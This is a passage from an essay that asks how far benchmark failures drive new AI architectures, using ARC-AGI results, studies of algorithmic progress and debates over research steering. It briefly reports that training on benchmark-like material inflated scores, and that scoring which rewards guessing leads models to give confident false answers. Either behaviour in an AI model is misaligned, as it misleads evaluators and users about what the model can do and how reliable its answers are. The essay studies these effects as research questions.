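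Other researchers have nevertheless taken up the idea, in papers such as *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) also builds on it, putting the recurrent layers developed for language models inside the loop.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC owes more to the benchmark. It has only 76,000 parameters and trains a new network on each puzzle for about 20 minutes to find the most compact description of the demonstrations. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues describe its network as carefully designed for these puzzles, so it is tailored to its benchmark, like the architectures built for SCAN.

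### ARC-AGI-2

The organisers released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. HRM scored 2% on the hidden puzzles, and TRM scored 7.8% on the public ones. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by the end of the year, at $2.20 a puzzle. The start-up Poetiq built a scaffold that has a model write programs, test them and fix the errors. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle.

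The 2025 contest winner, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. It combined test-time training on large amounts of artificial data with components based on TRM, so the new architecture contributed to a winning entry within months. The organisers awarded TRM the top paper prize and CompressARC the third. Neither was near the top of the leaderboard, so a contest that rewarded only scores might have overlooked both.

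A year later the benchmark was nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles and three other teams passed 85%. Large commercial models had already reached about 84% in the spring, according to IntuitionLabs.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest entries, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry used an existing open language model, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs separately, and another copy inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many choices of scaffold, training and software rather than to any single component.

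There is still room for very different methods. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Adding it to NVARC's system brought the combined score to 31.53%.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the organisers changed the format with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to experiment. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number that people need on their first attempt, and a system that matches the human number on every level gets 100%.

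The first results looked like those of 2020. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July the best verified score was only 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the problem was the organisers' standard scaffold, which lets a model keep notes between moves but discards its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Existing Claude models reached 99% on the public games with this scaffold. NVIDIA (2026)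 reported that its own scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

Newer models then did much better even with the standard scaffold. The adapter in the table below preserves a model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard scaffold | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

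ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Only weeks earlier, Zeng and colleagues had built a scaffold to make older models do something similar. Newer models had made SWE-agent's special commands unnecessary in the same way.

Tufa Labs won the offline contest, which excludes commercial models, with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

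### Why the scores rose

More computation clearly helped. It raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, and Poetiq's gains on ARC-AGI-2 came at almost 40 times the cost. But computation alone had done little for GPT-4o's predecessors, and it helps only when a model can use it to check and revise its work. That ability came largely from the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1.

Practice on similar puzzles also helped, though nobody knows how much. When the organisers checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The organisers concluded that its training data included a lot of ARC material, and they believe that such training is inflating scores on both sets of grid puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from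 memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on thousands of similar puzzles. This is very close to gaining skill through large amounts of training, which Chollet had designed the benchmark to prevent.

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of general improvement because its format was new. The best score with the standard scaffold rose from under 1% to 81.2% in about eight months. However, developers could practise on the public games, and by then they had a strong incentive to do so.

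Several of the largest gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the scaffold around an existing model, and Frieder's open system relied on a general-purpose model. The strongest commercial models might, however, contain unannounced architectural changes.

### How Chollet and the critics see it

Chollet treated o3's result as a real advance. The organisers say that ARC "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning systems in 2024, and they compare the benchmark to a canary. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that ARC caused the advance. Ordinary language models had made almost no progress on ARC while improving at nearly everything else, so the sudden rise in scores was a useful sign that something had changed. At the end of 2025, the organisers thought that closing the remaining accuracy gap on grid puzzles was a matter of engineering, but that matching human efficiency would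 still take new ideas.

Some critics doubt that the scores mean so much. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can apply to closely related tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the high scores to targeted effort. The critics have a good case on the grid puzzles, because scaffolds and training data have been tailored to the format. Chollet responds by making new tests, and means to continue until nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That guards against tailoring for a while, but each new format has lasted less time than the one before.

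### Verdict

All the main responses pass the precedence test in the narrow sense that they followed poor scores on ARC, although test-time training had existed in other forms for decades. The stated motives are mixed. HRM's designers wanted deeper computation and drew on neuroscience, and they tested their model on Sudoku and mazes as well as ARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau mentions language models' poor results on ARC but mainly set out to simplify HRM. On fit, the ablation shows that HRM's hierarchy did very little to fix the poor scores, and Vakde's Transformer suggests that TRM's recursion was not essential either. Looped networks were already several years old, so models like HRM and TRM would probably have appeared without ARC, though CompressARC probably would not have.

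The contest was better at attracting effort than at steering it towards new designs. The number of papers submitted rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026, and the paper awards brought attention to designs that would have been overlooked on a leaderboard. The organisers got some of the new ideas they had asked for, but the puzzles were solved mostly by test-time training, reasoning models and scaffolds, which developed older ideas further.

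## What studies of the whole field show about the sources of progress

Researchers who compared many models found that growth in computing power contributed about as much to progress in vision as better algorithms did, and more than they did in language. Changes in architecture account for only part of the progress from algorithms, and in language models most of that part may come from one change, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. Other researchers retested later changes to the Transformer and found that few helped.

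### Why famous cases can mislead

People study designs such as the residual network because those designs succeeded. They hear much less about benchmark failures that nobody fixed, or about architectures that researchers built in response to a failure and then abandoned.

Suppose a historian lists 200 tasks, 100 with a documented benchmark failure and 100 without. Within three years, a widely adopted new architecture appears for ten of the tasks with a failure and nine of those without. The failures would then have made almost no difference, yet a writer could tell a convincing story about how each of the ten led to a new architecture. Case studies cover successes like these ten and a few like the other nine, such as the Transformer, but they rarely cover tasks like the remaining 181, for which no such architecture appeared.

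Publishing habits make this worse because, as *Position* argues, researchers who work mainly to raise benchmark scores tend to underreport negative results. The choice of tasks can also mislead. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, repeats a warning from Katja Grace, who compared progress in fields such as chess and physics simulation. Grace called her estimates "optimistic" because people notice problems where progress is fast, and progress is probably faster on problems with good measures.

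A fair sample would start from benchmarks instead of successful designs. Researchers could take every benchmark published in a given year, judge which ones exposed a failure before learning what happened next, and follow them all for several years. Or they could pick proposed architectures at random and trace each one to its origin. Nobody appears to have done either on a large scale, but several studies provide partial evidence.

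### Dividing progress between algorithms and computation

For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) collected more than a hundred models tested on ImageNet. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its training computation, its number of training images and its year of publication. If later models did better than earlier ones with the same computation and data, Erdil and Besiroglu counted the difference as algorithmic progress.

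It is hard to divide the credit between algorithms and computation because each adds more when combined with the other. Suppose an old model scores 60%. A new algorithm alone would raise that to 65%, more computation alone to 70%, and both together to 85%. The algorithm adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. In this example, the method would credit the algorithm with 10 points and computation with 15.

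By this method, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, and computation accounts for the rest. From ResNet-50 to a very large Vision Transformer, algorithms account for 34%, computation for 41% and extra data for 25%. Across all the pairs of models that Erdil and Besiroglu compared, the algorithmic share ranges from about 25% to 70%. They give no separate figure for architecture, so the algorithmic share also includes better training methods.

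*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't explain by added labour and capital. The size of such an estimate doesn't show whether the progress came from a new layer, a better learning-rate schedule or cleaner data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their perplexity on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. The computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, they credit 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms.

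They also estimated the effect of the Transformer by itself as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. They estimated a gain of 7.2 for the Transformer over the other architectures in their data. With that gain, for example, if a Transformer reached a certain perplexity in 1,000 processor-hours, an LSTM would need 7,200.

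Gains of this kind multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues put the total gain from algorithms over nine years at about 22,000 times, which makes the Transformer's share

$$\frac{\log 7.2}{\log 22{,}000} \approx 0.20$$

The Transformer accounted for about three of the 14 doublings in efficiency. Over the same period, the computation used for training grew about a million times, or 20 doublings, so the Transformer provided roughly 8% of the combined growth, measured in doublings. The estimate of the Transformer's efficiency gain is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times, or 12% to 38% of algorithmic progress.

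### How much the Transformer contributed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment and at first could not find it. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its newer parts with older ones, including its activation functions, position encoding, normalisation and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters). Most of the newer parts saved less than half the computation. Their gains also overlapped, so that multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

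They then compared Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves imply that this advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. Extrapolating the curves to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the earliest form of the Transformer.

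The only other change that mattered more at larger scales was a training method, a new rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text. It contributed a further factor of 3.7. All the other changes in the count together contributed a factor of about 2.6, for a total of 3,360.

| Study | What it compares | Algorithms' share of all progress | Credit to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
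| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image models | 25–70% | No separate figure |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models | 5–40% | Transformer: 7.2 times, or 20% of algorithmic progress |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models trained for the study | Not estimated | Transformer: 352 times, or 72% of algorithmic progress |

The two estimates for the Transformer differ so much mainly because Ho and colleagues assumed that its advantage is almost the same at every scale. The experiments contradict that assumption, but the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they extended the curves to models with roughly a hundred thousand times as much computation. When they made the difference between the two slopes a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the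 Transformer and the new division of computation still accounted for most of it. If Whitfill, whose 2025 paper they cite, is right that selection bias in the older data inflated the estimate about tenfold, their central total is closer to the truth than 22,000.

The Transformer's gains therefore depended partly on growth in computation, since switching to it at the computing budgets of 2012 would have brought only a modest improvement. Estimates of progress also depend on which architecture is used as the reference. A series of ever larger Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because its design has not changed.

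These results suggest that only a few changes in architecture have very large effects. They give little support to the common account that benchmark failures drove architectural innovation, because the designers of the change that accounts for most of the total wanted faster training, and translation scores were still rising at the time.

### Most proposed changes to the Transformer did not transfer

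Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) studied a fairer sample of architectures in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. They rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in the same software and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed, except for a different optimiser for two variants, and tested every model on language understanding, summarisation, factual questions and translation.

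Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were usually small, such as a different activation function, or made the model slower or much larger. Some of the other helpful changes had been invented in the same software the team used, which suggests that a design may depend on details its inventors did not report.

A new design may need its own settings, so the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, the forerunner of today's looped models. It had first done worse than the standard Transformer on all four kinds of task, despite using almost four times as much computation. Only two of the configurations improved on that first result, and neither matched the standard Transformer. The team also asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

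One of the changes that did help was SwiGLU, an activation function that many language models now use. It raised the language understanding score from 71.7 to 76.0 without noticeably slowing the model. Noam Shazeer, who proposed it in 2020, offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence", so SwiGLU does very poorly on the stated motive test.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), testing 19 newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the standard model three times with different random seeds to see how much its score varied by chance. With a 5% significance threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 19 useless changes will look significant, so they set a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed it.

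Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. HybridNorm moves some of the normalisation steps. Training broke down in all three attempts to use it in a model with 3 billion parameters.

Hyper-connections, which DeepSeek had to stabilise before using, also failed at the larger size, after scoring 2 points below the standard model at the smaller one. However, Zhao and colleagues built a simplified version of hyper-connections, whose inventors had reported gains on far larger models. One set of tests at this scale can't show whether a design will be useful at a larger one.

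Some small improvements probably fell short of the strict threshold. Seven promising changes completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained the standard model only once at that size, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they were. But the score had varied by only about 0.2 points between runs of the smaller model, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The ranking of the seven changes bore little relation to their ranking at the smaller size, so a researcher could not have used small models to choose among them.

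### The hardware lottery

New architectures may fail to spread because they don't suit the available computers. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker pointed out that researchers had worked out the main parts of deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s but had to wait about two decades for suitable processors. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did a similar task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

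The Transformer fits this explanation well, since Shazeer and Uszkoreit both describe it as a design for modern chips. Hooker's example of a design held back by hardware is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed for image recognition. It relies on operations that current processors handle slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish algorithms that are better at any scale from those that are better only with more computing power. They cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer the same amount of computation as Yann LeCun's 1989 digit reader and found that it did badly. Someone who had thought of the Transformer in 1989 might therefore have tested it and given up.

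This is a better explanation of which designs succeed than of where they come from. Cheap graphics processors helped convolutional networks win, but the idea of a convolution came from elsewhere. The explanation is also hard to test, because hardly anyone has built chips for the losing designs. Benchmarks could still play a role. A benchmark may show that an old design has reached its limit, while the hardware determines which replacements can be trained well enough to compete.

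### Choosing designs by pretraining loss

Developers can also choose between designs without waiting for a benchmark failure, by measuring how well each one predicts text. They train small versions of two designs, plot the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) against computation, extend the curves to full size, and prefer the design with the lower predicted loss. Even a small reduction counts in favour of a new design, whether or not the current one has a known weakness.

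In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for making loss the central measure. Pachocki writes that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki proposes using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from inside the company.

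Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, considers the figures rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. But the gain could have come from architecture, data, training methods or more computation, so the figures don't show how much new designs contributed.

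Loss has two weaknesses as a guide to architecture. First, a model with a good loss can still have serious faults. Zhao and colleagues tested a form of attention that replaces the softmax with a different function. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average score on the 12 tests was 16 points lower. Second, designers can't learn from the loss what to change, so the H3 researchers turned to toy recall tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) calls loss a good candidate for one measure among several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which seems about right.

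Strictly speaking, held-out text with a scoring rule is a benchmark. A team that picks the lower of two curves is using that benchmark for selection, which it can do without anything having failed first, whereas in the common account a failure prompts the work.

### Benchmarks as a population

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (2021), Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues analysed about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to find which groups set records. Groups were more likely to improve on the best score if they kept returning to a benchmark, or if they included several institutions or both universities and companies. Persistence and collaboration may help, but well-funded groups can also afford more of both.

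In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the years before and after AlexNet, when the field turned to deep learning. Those who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to take it up. Researchers who stayed close to their earlier topics published more papers, but after AlexNet their work had less influence, as measured by citations. A decisive benchmark result may therefore persuade newcomers first, and a design's adoption depends partly on how much researchers would lose by switching to it.

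The largest survey of benchmarks, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) by Simon Ott and colleagues, covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Many were little used. Of the rest, a large share quickly approached saturation, where the best systems score so high that the benchmark can hardly separate them. Progress often came in sudden, unpredicted bursts. A collection like this could provide the fair sample that case studies lack, but someone would have to trace the cause of each burst, because a chart of scores doesn't show whether a sudden rise came from a new architecture, a larger dataset or a model that had memorised the answers.

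In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks that leading developers use to report their language models' performance. Nearly half were saturated, and older ones more often than newer ones. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation, but benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowd workers. A few families of general-purpose models, most of them Transformers, improved on nearly all the benchmarks together, which suggests that individual benchmark failures did not each lead to a new architecture.

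The choice of tasks can also determine which design looks best. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, some of whom had also created the Long Range Arena, showed that the ranking of models on several well-known benchmarks changed considerably when the tasks changed. Narang and colleagues' results show the same effect on a small scale, since a different design did best on each of their four kinds of task.

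| Task | Best modification | Score | Standard Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | Mixture of softmaxes | 76.77 | 71.66 |
| Summarisation | ReGLU activation | 18.36 | 17.78 |
| Factual questions | Switch Transformer | 26.19 | 23.02 |
| English-to-German translation | RMS normalisation | 27.14 | 26.62 |

The mixture of softmaxes, which scored highest on language understanding, did slightly worse than the standard Transformer on summarisation and factual questions. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. ImageNot suggests that large differences between architectures persist when the dataset changes, but most proposed modifications make only small differences, and which of these performs best can depend on the task researchers choose.

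## Steering research by choosing what to measure

Several researchers have argued that funders, governments and laboratories can direct AI research by publishing evaluations that current systems fail. Publishing them does seem to attract effort, especially when anyone can check quickly whether a change has helped. It less reliably leads researchers to invent a new kind of system, and it works worst for problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

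The proposal assumes that researchers will respond to the failure, that their response will address its cause, and that the fix will work in real use. Suppose a health ministry publishes a test in which systems answer questions about long patient records, and the best system gets 30% right. Researchers might ignore the test because it is expensive to run. They might train a model to look mainly at the last page, where most of the test's answers are. Or they might build a model that can follow long records but only typed ones, when half the records in hospitals are handwritten. The ministry would soon notice if nobody entered, but it might not notice the shortcut or the trouble with handwriting for years, because the score would be rising.

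### The case for publishing failures

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the field's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers share their data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on challenges with a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. A researcher can therefore repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and see whether the score goes up. If it does, others copy the change and add their own.

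Donoho argues that progress is slower when any of these practices is missing. In much clinical research, patient data is private, so teams have no common dataset. Without a challenge, researchers have no agreed number to improve. In the Netflix contest, teams could see who was winning but could not build on the winners' code. A funder who publishes a test but lets contestants keep their methods secret may therefore get a high score and learn little. Donoho adds that a set of random tweaks can win a close contest by luck.

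This supports steering research towards higher scores more than it supports steering research towards a particular design. Donoho thinks that other architectures, easier to explain and cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012, and that the investment would then have gone to their descendants. That is hard to confirm, because matching a result afterwards is much easier than thinking of the design beforehand. But if Donoho is right, a contest can determine which approach attracts investment without anyone choosing it.

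Shunyu Yao, one of SWE-agent's designers, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that AI now has a general recipe, which is to pretrain a large language model and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and act. A researcher's specialised method might improve results on a task by 5%, while the next general model might improve them by 30% without aiming at that task. Making the usual tests harder doesn't help, because the recipe soon solves the harder ones too. Yao therefore wants evaluators to question the assumptions behind their tests, so that researchers are "forced to invent new methods".

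One such assumption is that tasks are independent. A benchmark with 500 tasks normally runs each one from a fresh start and averages the results. An engineer who fixes fifty bugs in the same project gets to know the code, but a coding agent may know it no better at the end than at the beginning. A model with a good long-term memory would score no higher on such a benchmark, so its designers couldn't use the score to show that the memory helps. Another assumption is that the system works alone. A real customer-service agent has to keep asking the customer questions, so some newer tests include simulated users.

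Yao convincingly explains why harder tests stopped leading to new methods, but it is less certain that the remedy would work. ARC-AGI-3 dropped the assumption that the solver sees examples of the rule, yet general-purpose models with better scaffolds soon solved it.

Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar suggestion about continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new data without expensive retraining. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI systems may still be unable to do this over long periods partly because there are no strong benchmarks for it. The claim is plausible, but Nguyen offers no evidence for it. Researchers have had small tests of continual learning for over a decade, such as training a network on a series of differently scrambled versions of MNIST. They also know well that a network trained on new data tends to forget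 the old. A better benchmark would help if the small tests are too unlike the real problem, but the problem may just be very hard.

There is a good reason to pay people to build such benchmarks: ambitious researchers would rather invent methods, which can earn them far more citations. According to Yao, the report of the 2014 translation workshop, whose data the Transformer's designers used, has about 1,300 citations, while the Transformer paper has more than 160,000.

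### What leaderboards leave out

Benjamin Recht, who wrote one of the published replies to Donoho, agrees with much of the argument. In *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) calls a culture of frictionless reproducibility the main driver of progress in machine learning. Recht would add only one requirement, more openness about code, data and models, because outsiders who experiment on a company's closed model can learn little that lasts.

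In the reply that Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) quote in *Position*, Recht also warns that machine learning is like a vast genetic algorithm that concentrates on "goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the others. In hill climbing, people try many small changes and keep those that raise the score. This fails if a real improvement leaves the score at zero, as happened with DQN on Montezuma's Revenge. A funder therefore needs a test that current systems fail but on which a slightly better system would score slightly higher. OpenAI chose school arithmetic for GSM8K partly for this reason.

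Researchers may work for years to improve a clear score and still achieve little. In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, Gelman (2024) reprints computer scientist Jessica Hullman's remark about a graph in another researcher's talk. The graph showed certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer, on datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST. Each point was a paper that had advanced the record, yet the total gain over seven or eight years was small. This is a second-hand account of one graph, but it describes researchers who responded to a published failure and could not overcome it.

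Tests can also direct research toward the wrong problems. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that mathematics and science benchmarks reward skills few users need. Reiter adds that researchers often test coding models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, because SWE-bench is complicated and expensive to run. A funder who wants researchers to use a realistic test may therefore have to pay for running it as well as for building it.

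Lotfi and colleagues are most concerned about ideas whose value no current benchmark can show. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that judging nearly everything by benchmark scores makes this less likely, and they call the loss an "exaptation tax".

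One of their examples is the generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Its inventors did not claim that it produced better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Reviewers could therefore recognise a promising idea without a record score, though the decision may have been close.

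Neural translation is a better example. Researchers had built an early version by 1997, but statistical systems remained dominant until about 2014. A new approach had to compete with systems that researchers had tuned for years, and few people would work on it while it scored worse. Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation eventually proved itself on benchmarks, and that it first needed more computing power, more data and better training methods. Those shortages probably explain most of the delay. A funder who ignored the translation scores in 1997 could have kept more people working on neural networks, but could not have provided the processors available in 2014.

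Their best example is protein structure prediction. The field has held a regular contest, CASP, since the 1990s, and Donoho credits a sudden jump in its scores to ideas and energy from machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2, the system recognised in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, adapted architectures from machine translation. Nobody studying the CASP scores in 2010 would have concluded that the field needed advances in translation. But Bahdanau and colleagues invented attention while trying to fix a failure on a translation benchmark, so the example supports having many unrelated benchmarks as much as it supports protecting research from them.

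A more general objection is that the present system has been extremely productive. Hardt writes that if progress in AI is real, then benchmarks have "in some sense, worked". Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks drew on ideas that other people had kept alive, such as neural networks, which survived two periods when funding for AI collapsed. They admit that nobody can list the ideas that were lost, and compare the problem to protecting endangered species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. This is a reasonable argument for protecting some ideas whose value is still unknown, but it doesn't show how much support they should get.

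### Whether the remedies would have helped

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add other ways for work to succeed. Conferences would rank papers separately for novelty and for performance, and accept the best from each list. Organisers would choose partly at random among papers of similar quality that met a basic standard. Funders would support exploratory work for a limited time and review the results later.

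Separate rankings would make it easier to publish papers like the one on generative adversarial networks. But publication was not the main obstacle in Lotfi and colleagues' other examples. The LSTM and the early neural translator were both published in 1997, then had little influence for years. Long-term funding addresses that problem more directly, but Lotfi and colleagues want it to be temporary. Neural translation took about 17 years to start outperforming other methods, so a five-year grant would have run out long before then, and the later check would probably have recorded a failure.

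Partial lotteries are the easiest remedy to defend. Suppose 400 papers meet the standard, a conference has room for 100, and reviewers who rely on benchmark scores always rank the same 40 unusual papers at the bottom. Ranking would exclude all 40, but a lottery among the 400 would admit about ten. Some research funders already use such lotteries. A conference lottery would also produce evidence that the debate lacks. Chance alone would decide which unusual papers got in, so someone could compare what became of the accepted and rejected ones ten years later.

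Lotfi and colleagues also suggest treating disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a paper may be ahead of its time. This suggestion is less convincing, because they cite evidence that reviewers disagree a great deal anyway. A paper might receive scores of 2 and 9 because it is revolutionary or because one reviewer read it badly.

### A live trial: rewarding "I don't know"

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this persists partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. The paper proposes changing how the leading benchmarks score answers, instead of adding more hallucination tests, and says this may steer the field towards more trustworthy systems.

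Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, the expected score of a guess is

$$E = p - k(1-p)$$

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers ($k = 0$), so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. With a penalty of $k$ points, guessing raises the expected score only if the probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $k/(1+k)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

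The table shows how this affects two models that take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 of the questions correctly without guessing, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right.

| | Model that always guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong | 36 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 64 | 60 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | 28 | 60 |

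Under the usual scoring, the model with 36 false answers ranks first, so a developer who wanted the top place would have to train the other model to guess. Changing the penalty for false answers reverses the ranking without adding any questions, which makes it a very easy way to try to steer research. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and one that suits a pub quiz would be dangerously low for medical advice.

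Scoring is only part of the reason language models produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well, with probabilities that match how often things occur in text, should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Developers can reduce these falsehoods with further training, though Kalai and Vempala note that this tends to make the model's probabilities less accurate. New scoring rules could encourage that training, but they would not remove the original tendency, nor would they necessarily lead to a new architecture.

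In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Carbon ran at high effort and the Anthropic and OpenAI models at maximum effort, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

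The rate does not show how many false answers a user will get. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines to answer five has a rate of 50%. One that answers 40 correctly, gets six wrong and declines to answer 54 has a rate of 10%, although it makes more mistakes and is far less useful.

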